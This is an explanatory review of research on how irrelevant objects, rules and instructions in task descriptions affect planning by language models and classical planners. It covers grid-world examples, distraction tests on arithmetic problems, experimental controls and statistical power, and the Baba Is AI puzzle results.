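# How irrelevant objects, rules and instructions affect planning by language models

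## What makes an object or a rule irrelevant to a plan?

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. Examples include delivering parcels with a fleet of trucks and fetching a mug from a kitchen. A plan is a sequence of the allowed actions that turns the starting state into one in which the goal holds, and automated planning is the field of artificial intelligence that studies how to find plans. Since the 1970s, researchers have written search programs, called classical planners, for tasks written in a formal language. More recently, they have also given planning tasks to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can take the description in ordinary English.

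Descriptions of planning tasks usually contain more than the plan needs. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot that has to boil potatoes. The potatoes, pots and forks are relevant to its plan, but the hundreds or thousands of other objects in its records are not. House rules about the carpet or instructions for another job can be just as irrelevant. A language model that plans well from a bare description may plan worse from a full one. To test this, an experimenter has to be able to identify which items the plan could do without.

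A language model used as a planner can write the whole plan before any action is carried out, or it can choose one action at a time, with a simulator or robot carrying out each action and reporting the new situation before the model chooses again. Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, call these offline and online planning. The difference matters when a description contains irrelevant items. An online planner that misjudges where an object lies can recover if it learns that a step has failed, which an offline planner can't do because it has already written its whole plan. However, an online planner may have to reread the same irrelevant items at every step.

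### The red ball

Much of the research uses grid worlds, which are simulations where an agent moves between square cells and handles objects. A widely used one is MiniGrid, which Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Minigrid & Miniworld* as a flat grid where each cell is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a ball. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes doors) and done. By default nothing happens at random, and a line of text called the mission states the goal. They designed MiniGrid for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The agent often sees only the part of the grid in front of it. Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, adapted worlds of this kind for language models by writing out the entire grid as text, with the coordinates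 of every object.

In one of their prompts, the grid is 8×8 including its outer walls, and coordinates start from (0,0) at the top left, with the second number increasing downwards. The agent is at (5,3) facing south, a red ball is at (5,1), and a grey ball is at (3,3). The mission is to go to the red ball, which here means standing in a neighbouring cell and facing it. The agent can turn left twice to face north, then step forward to (5,2), with the red ball directly ahead. The plan is therefore left, left, forward, and it would be the same without the grey ball.

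If the grey ball is moved to (5,2), the prompt stays the same length, but the ball now blocks the one cell that the original plan entered. An agent that can only turn and move has to go round it: right, forward, right, forward, forward, right. This takes the agent west to (4,3) and north to (4,1), then turns it east to face the red ball. The plan now takes six actions instead of three, and going round the other side also takes six.

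The restriction to turning and moving matters. Malek and colleagues' prompt also offers a pick-up action, and the documentation for the level on which they modelled the room, the Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball Grey*, lists that action as usable. An agent that can pick up the grey ball needs four actions: left, left, pickup, forward. The added difficulty is therefore one action if the agent may pick up objects, and three if it may only turn and move.

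### The removal test

An item is irrelevant to a plan if deleting it would not change which plans are valid, or at least which are shortest. Here, a distractor is an added item that is irrelevant in this sense, such as the grey ball at (3,3). An obstacle is an added object that blocks a route and so changes the valid or shortest plans, as the same ball does at (5,2).

An object can meet one half of the definition and not the other, and this happens more often than one might expect. For example, a roundabout plan might send the agent west through (3,3), where the grey ball is, before it turns back for the red ball. This plan would work if the grey ball were removed. The ball therefore changes which plans are valid, and it counts as a distractor only by the looser criterion, which concerns shortest plans. The same is true of nearly every solid object in a grid. A model that tends to write roundabout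 plans can therefore collide with a distractor without any lapse of attention.

*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) makes the test exact for fluents, the individual facts and quantities that make up a state. A fluent is irrelevant if deleting it gives a smaller task whose optimal plans are also optimal for the original. The ball at (5,2) is relevant by this test, because the best plan without it, "left, left, forward", does not work in the original task.

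They also call something trivially irrelevant if it does not matter from any starting state, and conditionally irrelevant if it does not matter from the given starting state but would from another. In their example, an agent in a playroom has to frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, which works only while music is playing. The thermostat never matters, so it is trivially irrelevant. The light switch matters if the music is off, because the button that starts the music works only with the lights on. If the music is already playing, the agent can ignore both the lights and the music, as long as it does not press the button that stops the music.

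A coarser distinction goes back to *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* (Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler, 1997). The paper calls information completely irrelevant if no solution uses it, and solution-irrelevant if some solutions use it but at least one does not. It adds a version that accounts for plan length, which is needed when, for example, parcels can all be delivered without a spare truck but only by a longer plan. An experimenter could treat that truck as irrelevant when scoring a model on reaching the goal, but not when scoring the length of its plan.

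Silver and colleagues define which objects are sufficient for planning, rather than which are irrelevant. A set of objects is sufficient if a planner given only those objects produces a plan that works in the full task. If the set leaves out the key to a locked door, the planner finds no plan, and if it leaves out an obstacle, the planner finds a plan that fails in the full task.

### Distractors in BabyAI

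The idea that an agent should learn to ignore things has been part of grid-world research for years. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, built 19 levels on top of MiniGrid, which are now part of MiniGrid, according to the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments*. Each level pairs a grid with an instruction in a small artificial subset of English, such as "open the door on your left", and a verifier checks whether the agent has carried it out. *BabyAI* lists 13 competencies and marks which ones each level requires. "Ignoring Distractors" means finding one's way among boxes, keys and balls of any colour, or, in a milder form, among grey boxes only. The paper lists "Unblocking the Way", which means moving objects that block the route, separately. Sixteen of the 19 levels require ignoring distractors, and five require unblocking.

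This is close to the distinction between distractors and obstacles, but not identical to it. In BabyAI, an object that the agent can walk round counts as something to ignore even if the detour makes the plan longer, and the definition of the competency does not rule out objects on the shortest route. Malek and colleagues depart further from the removal test, using "distractors" for items that they place to obstruct the agent's path. Readers therefore need to check where the objects are, because the label alone is not enough to tell what an experiment measured.

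BabyAI also covers objects only. Descriptions of tasks can contain at least six kinds of irrelevant item, and a planner needs different information to dismiss each of them. The red-ball room can hold them all:

| Added item | Example | Grounds for dismissing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inert object | The grey ball at (3,3) | It lies off the route |
| Object resembling the target | A red key, or a green ball | It matches the target in colour or in shape, but not in both |
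| Inactive rule | "While the alarm is on, the agent may not move north", with the alarm off | Its condition is false and will stay false |
| Active rule that refers to nothing present | "A locked door opens only with a key of its own colour", in a room without doors | No object in the room falls under it |
| Unneeded tool | The toggle action, in the same room | No step towards the goal uses it |
| Stray instruction | A note on the floor with the words "go to the grey ball" | It does not come from the person who set the goal |

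A small change can make several of these relevant. If the mission is to go to "a red ball", a second red ball is another target, because BabyAI's verifier accepts any object that fits the description, and it may well make the task easier. The alarm rule is irrelevant only while the alarm stays off, so if the agent can reach a switch that turns it on, the rule becomes conditionally relevant, like the lights in the playroom. A tool becomes relevant if it offers a shortcut.

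Stray instructions are the hardest to classify. If the user writes "and pick up the grey ball on the way", deleting those words changes the goal, so a model that ignores them has made a mistake. If the same words appear in a document that the agent happens to open, they don't change what the user wants. The removal test therefore works for instructions only once it is clear whose words define the goal.

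### What irrelevant objects cost a search program

Irrelevant objects slow down classical planners too, for a reason that has nothing to do with language. A formal task description gives each action in general form, with blanks called parameters: move a block from one place to another, say. Most planners begin by filling in the blanks with actual objects, a step known as grounding. In the notation of *STRIPS Action Discovery* (2020), the candidates for k parameters are all the ordered lists of k objects from the task. With n objects there are n choices for each blank, so the action has up to

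n × n × … × n = nᵏ

concrete versions. For an action with three parameters, ten objects give 1,000 versions and twenty give 8,000. Doubling the objects multiplies the count by eight. This is an upper limit, since a blank may accept only trucks, or only cities.

*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) reports that no planner in the first competition, in 1998, solved a problem with more than about 25,000 ground actions, and that performance became unreliable beyond 10,000. If all objects are of the same type, a single action with three parameters produces more than 10,000 ground actions with 22 objects and more than 25,000 with 30. Planners have improved a great deal since then, but extra objects can still slow them. When Silver and colleagues added extraneous objects to small sufficient sets in several competition domains, the planner Fast Downward took substantially longer.

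The number of possible states also grows, because each independent yes-or-no fact doubles it. Kumar and colleagues built a task in the video game Minecraft with about 10¹³⁵ states, and a leading planner took over 57 minutes to find an optimal plan. After they deleted the parts of the description that the task did not need, the planner took just over three and a half minutes.

None of this arithmetic applies directly to a language model. Going from ten objects to twenty doubles the length of its object list rather than multiplying it by eight, and the model doesn't enumerate the nᵏ actions unless its written reasoning tries combinations one by one. If irrelevant objects harm a language model's planning, the cause is probably something other than the growth in possible actions.

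### How classical planning discards what it does not need

Nebel and colleagues measured the problem on the blocks world, a standard test task in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. In one series of tests, they left blocks on the table that the plan did not need. In another, they gave the robot a paint action and a range of colours, but every block started white and had to be white at the end. They ran Graphplan, then the fastest planner, which works forwards from the starting state, and UCPOP, which works backwards from the goal. Extra colours slowed Graphplan but did not affect UCPOP's search. Extra blocks slowed both, Graphplan far more. Graphplan was so much faster on taller stacks that it stayed ahead of UCPOP despite the slowdown. These were single runs on one workstation.

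Chaining through the task is the simplest way to find irrelevant facts. Working backwards, a program collects the actions that could produce a goal fact, then the facts those actions require, then the actions that could produce those facts, until it finds nothing new. Anything it has not reached is irrelevant. The same procedure works forwards from the starting state. Both directions take little computation and never discard anything useful, but they fail to detect many irrelevant facts and actions. In the colour series, the goal mentions white, so backward chaining keeps the paint action, although no sensible plan uses it.

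Nebel and colleagues proved that deciding whether an item is completely irrelevant or solution-irrelevant is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as deciding whether a plan exists. They therefore wrote a heuristic filter, which can be wrong. It chains backwards from the goal, ignores conflicts between actions, and looks for the smallest set of starting facts that could support the goal. Suppose that facts a, b and c hold at the start and that the goal is x and y. One action produces x from a and b, another produces x from b and c, and y comes from c alone. Either {a, b, c} or {b, c} could support the goal, so the filter keeps b and c and drops a.

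On one large blocks-world task, the filter cut Graphplan's time from 319 seconds to 26, with the same 18-step plan. On a navigation task where Graphplan had run out of memory after 24 hours, filtering and planning together took 26 seconds. But in some transport tasks the filter removed useful vehicles, which made the plans longer, and in one set of tasks it removed a rocket that was needed to solve them. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *RIFO Revisited*, later found that on most of their test tasks the filter took longer than a newer planner needed to solve the whole task. They replaced it with narrower methods that discard actions only from the simplified task that such planners use to estimate their distance from the goal. One of these methods provably never makes the simplified task unsolvable.

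Later planners mostly remove only what is safe to remove. Fast Downward builds a graph of which variables influence which others, then deletes every variable that cannot affect the goal, directly or through other variables, along with the actions that go with it (*The Fast Downward Planning System*, 2011). The method of Kumar and colleagues also uses the starting state, so it can drop the lights when the music is already playing. They proved that their pruning always keeps at least one optimal plan.

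An experimenter who adds the items on purpose has an easier task than any of these programs, because they need only a planner that can solve one small task with and without the item, not a general detector. On a grid like the red-ball room, an exhaustive search does this almost at once, so experimenters have little reason not to check whether an added object is irrelevant.

### How well language models plan on standard problems

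The best language models have caught up with classical planners on standard competition problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. They accepted valid plans of any length and used a program to check each one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, while the best classical planner, with half an hour for each task, solved 234. GPT-3.5, a few years older, solved none. Gemini did clearly better than the best planner at making sandwiches and tightening nuts, but it solved only 16 planetary rover tasks to the planner's 34. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures are better read as a lower bound on current performance. The results do not extend to every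 format, since Malek and colleagues found that success on text versions of BabyAI grids still falls steeply as the required plan gets longer.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but the number of tasks solved dropped to 231 for Gemini and 152 for GPT-5. So the models use the meanings of the words, which usually helps them. But it also means they might confuse a red key with a red ball, which a search program could never do.

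These scores are weak evidence of how well a model can plan around irrelevant material, such as the clutter in a room. To test their pruning method on older competition domains, Kumar and colleagues had to add irrelevant material to the problem files, because such domains generally contain too little of it to affect search time. Corrêa and colleagues used mostly different domains, but these come from the same tradition of compact, purpose-built problems and so probably contain little irrelevant material too.

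## How can a test separate distraction from difficulty?

Standard planning problems contain little irrelevant material, so experimenters have to add some and compare a model's success with and without it. The method comes from tests on school arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection. In one problem, Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, deposits 15 and withdraws 4, and the model has to give her balance. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as 10 dollars. The correct answer is still 76 dollars, but the model also subtracted the rent and answered 66 under each of three ways of prompting.

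### Irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic

To build the GSM-IC test, Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these need two steps of reasoning, and the others need up to seven. The researchers varied the added sentence in three ways: whether it was on the problem's topic, whether it named a stranger or a relative or neighbour of a character, and whether its number was close in size to those in the problem. This produced 58,052 modified problems, and they checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged.

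The experiments used a random sample of 4,000 modified problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a worked example including its reasoning steps, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the modified ones. It solved fewer problems when the added sentence was on-topic (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%), and fewer when the sentence was about a character's relatives or neighbours (68.3%) than when it was about strangers (76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

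Normalised accuracy is the score on modified problems divided by the score on the originals, here 72.4 / 95.0 = 76.2%. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which the model solves every modified version, here only 6.0%. It is this low largely because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time, since 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

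GSM-IC set the pattern for later work, but its main result combines distraction with other effects. Shi and colleagues did not try adding a meaningless sentence of the same length, so the 22.6-point drop includes any loss that an extra sentence of any kind would have caused. The difference in scores between on-topic and off-topic sentences is better evidence of distraction, because both versions contain an added sentence. They also chose problems that a model had already solved, which probably inflated the score on the originals. Because GSM-IC adds only one sentence per problem, it cannot show how the harm grows with the number of distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) set out to test this.

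### What else an added item can change

An object or rule added to a planning task can lower a model's success for several reasons other than distraction, and each reason needs its own control.

| What may change | How an added item changes it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | The model has more to read | Placeholder text of the same length |
| Position and order | The item separates facts that belong together | Relevant text in the same order and relative position |
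| Solution length | A ball on the route forces a detour | A solver that confirms the plan is unchanged |
| Inference steps | The answer now depends on more facts | Fixed depth with a growing number of distractors |
| Perception load | Objects run together in the camera image | The same scene written out as text |
| Crowding | Less free space surrounds the route | Equal object counts on grids of different size |
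| Ambiguity of the goal | A second object fits the description | A goal that still picks out one target |
| Resemblance to the target | A green ball is easier to confuse with a red ball than a box is | Varied similarity with a fixed number of items |

All of these controls work best in a paired design, in which the model gets the same instance with and without the added item. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) instead used a new random set of 56 GSM8K problems for each experiment, so differences between kinds of added text partly reflect which problems were drawn. Its irrelevant documents filled up to 90% of the model's context window, and the prompt introduced them as "some context you may find useful". Scores fell by about 56 points on average, but in roughly 30% of these runs the models gave no answer, and many fell into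 endless repetition. These results could come from distraction, from the length of the prompt, or from telling the models that the irrelevant documents might be useful.

**Text length.** A placeholder control replaces the distractors with text of the same length that is unrelated to the task. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) uses a version of this control for questions about a set of documents. Its easiest filler repeats the sentence "The grass is green", and its harder passages are more closely related to the question. All of them are about 100 to 150 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

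Many experiments vary the number of distractors without controlling for text length. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, put an arithmetic problem among others that the model had to ignore, and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 89.3% with the problem alone, 87.8% with nine others and 75.3% with 49 others. The design was carefully paired, since each larger set contained all the smaller ones and the target problem kept its relative position. But the text grew along with the number of problems, so the 14-point drop can't be attributed to the distractors alone.

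In the same experiments, when Gupta and colleagues shuffled the lines of all the arithmetic problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt contained the same sentences. An experimenter who scatters irrelevant facts among the relevant ones, instead of keeping them in a block, may therefore be measuring the effect of the broken order.

Problems with more objects often have longer plans, so we would expect a model to solve fewer of them even if irrelevant objects never distracted it. In the tasks generated for *What's the Plan?* (2024), blocks-world plans averaged 8.3 actions for problems with 2 to 5 objects and 88.5 for problems with 11 to 25. On MiniGrid, plans averaged 19.5 actions with one or two objects and 27.3 with three to eight.

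After an object is added, a solver should confirm that every shortest plan from the clean version still works. Checking only that the shortest plan is as long as before can miss an object that blocks some of those plans. Suppose an agent moves one cell north or east at a time, without turning, and has to get from (0,0) to (2,2). It can order its two moves north and two moves east in six ways, and a ball at (1,1) blocks four of these routes. The shortest plan still takes four moves, but a model that picked one of the six routes at random would now fail two times out of three.

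The solver may fail on large tasks. *MinePlanner* (2023) applied task scoping, which prunes provably irrelevant objects and actions, to planning problems in large Minecraft worlds. Task scoping could not process the hard versions, which contained many irrelevant objects, because it first has to ground the whole task. In such cases, it is easier to make the objects irrelevant by construction. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) did this for a robot planner that is not a language model. The extra blocks sat off the table, where they could not get in the way, but they had the same type as the useful blocks, so the planner could not discard them by type alone. The planner's success rate did not drop much with as many as 100 extra blocks.

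*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a series of statements changes what several people are wearing, eating or listening to, and the model has to report one fact about one person at the end. Statements that never affect this person are true distractors. Researchers can separately set the total number of statements, the complexity of each puzzle and the share of distractors. But at a fixed total, adding distractors means removing relevant statements, which leaves fewer inference steps. In a puzzle of 100 statements, raising the share of distractors from 5% to 95% reduces the number of relevant updates from 95 to five.

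Kaiser and colleagues found that accuracy often followed a U-shape as the share of distractors changed. A likely reason is that there is little to ignore when the share is low and little to work out when it is high. To isolate the effect of distractors, an experimenter has to add them while keeping the number of relevant steps fixed, as Yang and colleagues do, and then account for the added length separately.

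In embodied tasks, where the model directs a robot or simulated body, an extra object can disrupt vision before it affects planning. *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025) warns that a vision model may mistake objects close together in the camera view for a single connected object and then pick the wrong target. If the drop in performance disappears when the model gets a written list of the same objects, perception was the cause.

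Written grids have a related problem, because adding objects raises both their number and their density. To separate the two, an experimenter can put the same eight objects in a room with 36 open cells and in a room with 144. The object lists are about equally long, but the density falls from 22% to under 6%. If the start and the target are equally far apart in both rooms, lower success in the small room means that crowding makes the task harder. If success is the same in both, the number of objects matters more than their density.

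An added item can also make the goal unclear. In one GSM-IC problem, Kim plants cherry pits and sells some of the saplings, and the question is how many "she" has left. After Shi and colleagues added a sentence about Kim's mother planting potatoes, "she" could mean Kim or her mother, so they changed the question to name Kim.

An ambiguous prompt may have contributed to one of Gupta and colleagues' largest results. The models saw pairs of codes such as "ho" and "!ho", and had to infer the rule and apply it to a new code. When the distractors were pairs on the same subject that followed a different rule, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 21.0%. But the prompt does not seem to mark which examples set the rule for the new code, so more than one answer may have been defensible. Accuracy was also below the 33% expected from guessing among the three permitted rules, which suggests that the models often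 followed the distractors' rule.

Varying how closely the distractors resemble the target, while controlling for prompt length, gives some of the clearest evidence of distraction. Gupta and colleagues gave models a target arithmetic problem along with nine others. The models solved 87.8% of the targets when the other problems had different settings, and 79.7% when they shared the target's setting but needed different calculations. Prompt length could not explain the difference, because it distinguished the two versions no better than chance. In another kind of task, the model follows a chain of named substances or objects, and the names in the question identify the right chain. Accuracy on that task was four points higher with similar distractors.

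*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for looking up facts. Every prompt held 300 records padded to equal length, and the right record appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Accuracy still depended on how easily the other records could be confused with the right one. These tests cover retrieval and short reasoning, so they are better evidence that the method works than of how large any effect on planning would be.

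### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model plans routes in rooms like the one with the red ball, where the agent can only turn and move. It succeeds in 90% of clean rooms. With placeholder text as long as the description of some extra objects, it succeeds in 86%, and with the objects themselves, all of them off the route, it succeeds in 70%. The total drop splits into two parts:

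90 − 70 = (90 − 86) + (86 − 70) = 4 + 16

Four points belong to length and 16 to distraction.

A second experimenter scatters the same number of objects at random. Some block the route, so the shortest plan grows from six actions to ten, and success falls to 58%, 32 points lower than in the clean rooms. To find out how much of this drop comes from the longer plan, the experimenter builds another version that replaces the blocking objects with walls and the rest with placeholder text. The agent still needs a ten-action plan but has no loose objects to ignore.

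| Version (invented figures) | Shortest plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 actions | 90% |
| Placeholder text | 6 actions | 86% |
| Objects off the route | 6 actions | 70% |
| Walls on the route, placeholder text | 10 actions | 68% |
| Scattered objects, some on the route | 10 actions | 58% |

Of the 32 points, 4 come from the added text, 18 from the longer plan (86 − 68) and 10 from distraction (68 − 58). The naive comparison overstates the distraction from both kinds of object and ranks them in the wrong order. It attributes 32 points to the scattered objects and 20 to the ones off the route, but distraction accounts for only 10 and 16 of those points.

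This kind of subtraction has limits. Distraction may do more damage in longer plans because they have more steps that can go wrong, so an effect measured on six-action plans may not hold for ten-action ones. Placeholder text is also an imperfect control because a model may ignore one repeated sentence more easily than ordinary prose. If so, some of the 16 points come from processing meaningful text. Adding a version with meaningful sentences on an unrelated subject would help measure this effect.

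### Finding where the plan went wrong

An agent's plan often shows whether the distractor caused a particular failure, which a success rate doesn't. In the red-ball room, an agent that ends up facing the grey ball has approached the wrong object. An agent that picks up the grey ball on its way to the red ball has taken an unneeded step, even though it reaches the goal. An agent that walks into a wall has more likely lost track of its position, which could have happened in an empty room too.

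The experimenter still has to count the same errors in the clean and placeholder versions, because an agent may end up beside the grey ball's cell by accident. In some failures, the distractor doesn't appear in the model's working. In one GSM-IC problem, a bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the added sentence describes what her neighbour buys every ten months. The model never used the number ten, but it calculated the cost of twelve bars a year for Maria instead of six. A paired comparison can detect such failures, which a search for the distractor in the model's working would miss.

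Yang and colleagues score the reasoning in arithmetic tests as well as the answer, by checking whether each step is correct and whether the solution stays on the required path. A planning test can do the equivalent by running the plan in a simulator and recording the first action that fails and the number of actions beyond the minimum. Running the plan also avoids rejecting correct answers because of their wording. In a sample of 200 answers to one set of questions, *The First Drop of Ink* found 36 that were right in substance but counted as wrong because the wording did not match.

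A test can also measure how much a model reasons. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more reasoning tokens and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not have this effect on the number of reasoning tokens, so input length alone does not explain the increase. If a model still solves every task, extra reasoning may be the only sign that distractors affected it.

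### Scores near 0% or 100%

If a model solves 3% of the clean tasks, distractors can lower its score by at most three points, however badly they mislead it. A model that scores near 100% has room to fall, but the tasks may be so easy for it that it can cope with distractors without losing points. In Kaiser and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 scored 100% with 20 statements and 98% with 50, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 71% to 40%. GPT-5's score on the shorter puzzles can't be used to determine whether anything made them harder for it.

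Suppose that distractors always cut the odds of success to a third of their original value. A model that succeeds 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 3, so its success rate drops to 25%. The same change takes a model from 95% to 86%, from 99% to 97%, and from 5% to just under 2%. The drop is 25 points for a model that starts at 50%, but only two or three points for one that starts at 99% or 5%. It therefore makes sense to choose tasks that the model solves perhaps half to four-fifths of the time without distractors. For strong models, this means making the distractor-free tasks harder as well.

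Absolute and relative drops can disagree about which model or method handles distraction better. In GSM-IC, chain-of-thought prompting lost 22.6 points, from 95.0% to 72.4%, while a version without a worked example lost 15.0, from 44.0% to 29.0%. The version without an example had the smaller absolute drop but the larger relative drop, because it kept 65.9% of its original score and the other kept 76.2%. Both measures are valid, but a paper that reports only one can make either method look more robust. Publishing the success rates with and without the distraction lets readers calculate both drops.

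Normalised accuracy can also overstate the share of solved problems that stay solved, because its numerator includes problems the model solved only in their modified version. Paired results let researchers count these problems separately from those solved in both versions.

### How many pairs are enough?

In a paired comparison, only the instances that the model solves in one version and fails in the other provide information about which version is harder. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for this kind of paired data, compares how many instances the model solves only without distractors to how many it solves only with them. The second group is rarely empty, because models often give different answers to the same question on different runs.

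The usual convention is to want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation for the smallest effect that meets it. Rearranged for the number of pairs n, it is

n ≈ 7.85 × p / δ²

where p is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the effect. For a 5-point effect, δ is 0.05. If 10% of pairs disagree (say 7.5% solved only when clean and 2.5% only with distractors), the experiment needs about 314 pairs. If 20% disagree, it needs 628.

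Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many pairs are needed to detect a difference between success rates of 65% and 60% when the paired results have a correlation of 0.30. About a third of the pairs then have one success and one failure, and the comparison needs 1,028 pairs. Without pairing, it would need about 1,470 instances in each condition. Kotawala compares two models on the same questions, but the calculation is the same for one model in two conditions.

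Many experiments are smaller than this. With 20% disagreement, a test of one model can reliably detect an effect of about 9 points or more using 200 instances, or about 17 points or more using 56. In the worked example, 200 pairs would be more than enough to detect the 16-point effect of distraction but too few to reliably detect the 4-point effect of length. Finding no significant effect of the placeholder text would therefore not show that length was harmless.

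More versions of the same few problems add less information than their number suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that questions from a common source are not independent, and that treating them as independent can make the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, appear to be a third of its true size. GSM-IC's 58,052 problems come from 100 originals, so the effective sample for conclusions about arithmetic problems in general may be much closer to 100.

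Running each instance several times helps because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against making the model less random for this purpose, because that can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

### Wrong answers that are also called distractors

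In multiple-choice tests, a "distractor" is a wrong answer option. *NavBench* (2025), which tests navigation in models that take in both images and text, uses the word this way. In 1,200 of its questions, the model sees a route through a building and must choose the matching instruction from five. The four distractors come from four methods: taking an instruction for an unrelated route, swapping direction words such as "left", swapping landmarks, and shuffling the steps. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) similarly uses similar but incorrect actions as the wrong options in its planning questions.

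The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are part of its difficulty. Deleting one of NavBench's four wrong options raises a random guesser's expected score from 20% to 25%, and a model has to compare the options to choose one. A low score on such questions is therefore not evidence that irrelevant objects in the building would mislead the model.

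## What happens when a puzzle contains irrelevant objects and rules together?

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules lie on the grid along with the objects. Each rule is a row of word tiles, such as [wall is stop], and the player can push the tiles to break rules and make new ones. To find out whether a wall matters, a player has to look at both the wall and the tiles that refer to it.

In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) built a simplified version of the puzzle game Baba Is You on MiniGrid. The player controls baba, a white triangle. A rule is active only if a noun tile, an [is] tile and a property tile line up horizontally in that order. The player wins by reaching an object that an active rule makes "win". In one puzzle, a wall stands between baba and a door, [wall is stop] is active, and the tiles [is win] have no noun in front of them. The winning plan is to push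 a tile out of [wall is stop], push [door] into place to make [door is win], and walk to the door.

In this version, an object blocks movement only if an active rule gives it the property "stop", so an extra key or ball is not an obstacle, even if it lies on the shortest route.

### Five versions of one task

Cloos and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all available in May 2024. Each model received a written description of the game and ten images of example puzzles with their winning plans. The model then explained how to get from each image to its plan, described a general algorithm, and applied the algorithm to an image of a new puzzle. Each step in a plan could be going to an object, making a rule or breaking a rule. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the winning plan. Each model gave 25 answers in each condition, five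 for each of five random seeds, with new examples and new test puzzles for each seed.

In the distractor tests, the correct plan was always to go to the winning object. The model had to name the target but did not have to work out the route. The table shows the five conditions in order, with a ball as the target in each. The last two columns show how well two shortcuts would work.

| Condition | Objects | Tiles, besides [baba is you] | Pick any object | Copy the noun from a win rule |
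|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | Ball | [ball is win] | Always right | Always right |
| Extra object | Ball, key | [ball is win] | Right half the time | Always right |
| Extra noun tile | Ball | [ball is win], loose [door] | Always right | Always right |
| Extra object and noun tile | Ball, key | [ball is win], loose [door] | Right half the time | Always right |
| Extra object and active rule | Ball, key | [ball is win], [door is win] | Right half the time | Right half the time |

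In the last condition there is no door on the grid, so [door is win] is active but refers to nothing.

GPT-4o answered every puzzle correctly in the first four conditions. All three models did worse when the grid contained an extra object and a win rule for a missing object. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Google models, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers then repeated all five conditions with a grey wall down the middle of the grid. The tiles for [wall is stop] were on the grid but not lined up, so baba could walk through the wall and the correct answers stayed the same. Mean accuracy was lower for all three models. Like the lights in Kumar and colleagues' playroom, the wall and its tiles are conditionally irrelevant, because they matter only if someone pushes the tiles into line.

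### Other explanations for the drop

The table suggests that models may be copying the noun from the win rule, which gets full marks in the first four conditions without looking at the objects at all. Copying the noun also worked in all ten worked examples, which contained no distractors, and each model based its algorithm on those examples. GPT-4o's perfect scores therefore don't show that it had noticed the extra objects and dismissed them. The more obvious reading of the results is that models can ignore an irrelevant object or an irrelevant tile, but not an irrelevant object together with an irrelevant rule.

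A rule for a missing object is a distractor by the removal test. But to dismiss it, a solver has to find every active win rule, look for the object each one names, and discard the rules whose objects are missing. No other condition requires this check. The instructions stated that a plan can only use objects that are present, so the models had the information they needed. Even so, some of the drop may come from a missing step in the algorithm, which would make the task harder whether or not the extra rule attracted the model's attention.

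The failures also include errors of vision. Cloos and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's failures from the last condition, on a grid with a door and a key but no ball. GPT-4o correctly reported that [door is win] and [ball is win] were both active. It then gave coordinates for a nonexistent blue ball, wrongly claimed that the key blocked the path to the door, and chose the ball. The rule about the ball may have caused GPT-4o to hallucinate one, which would be a fairly strong form of distraction, or GPT-4o may have misread the blue key as two objects.

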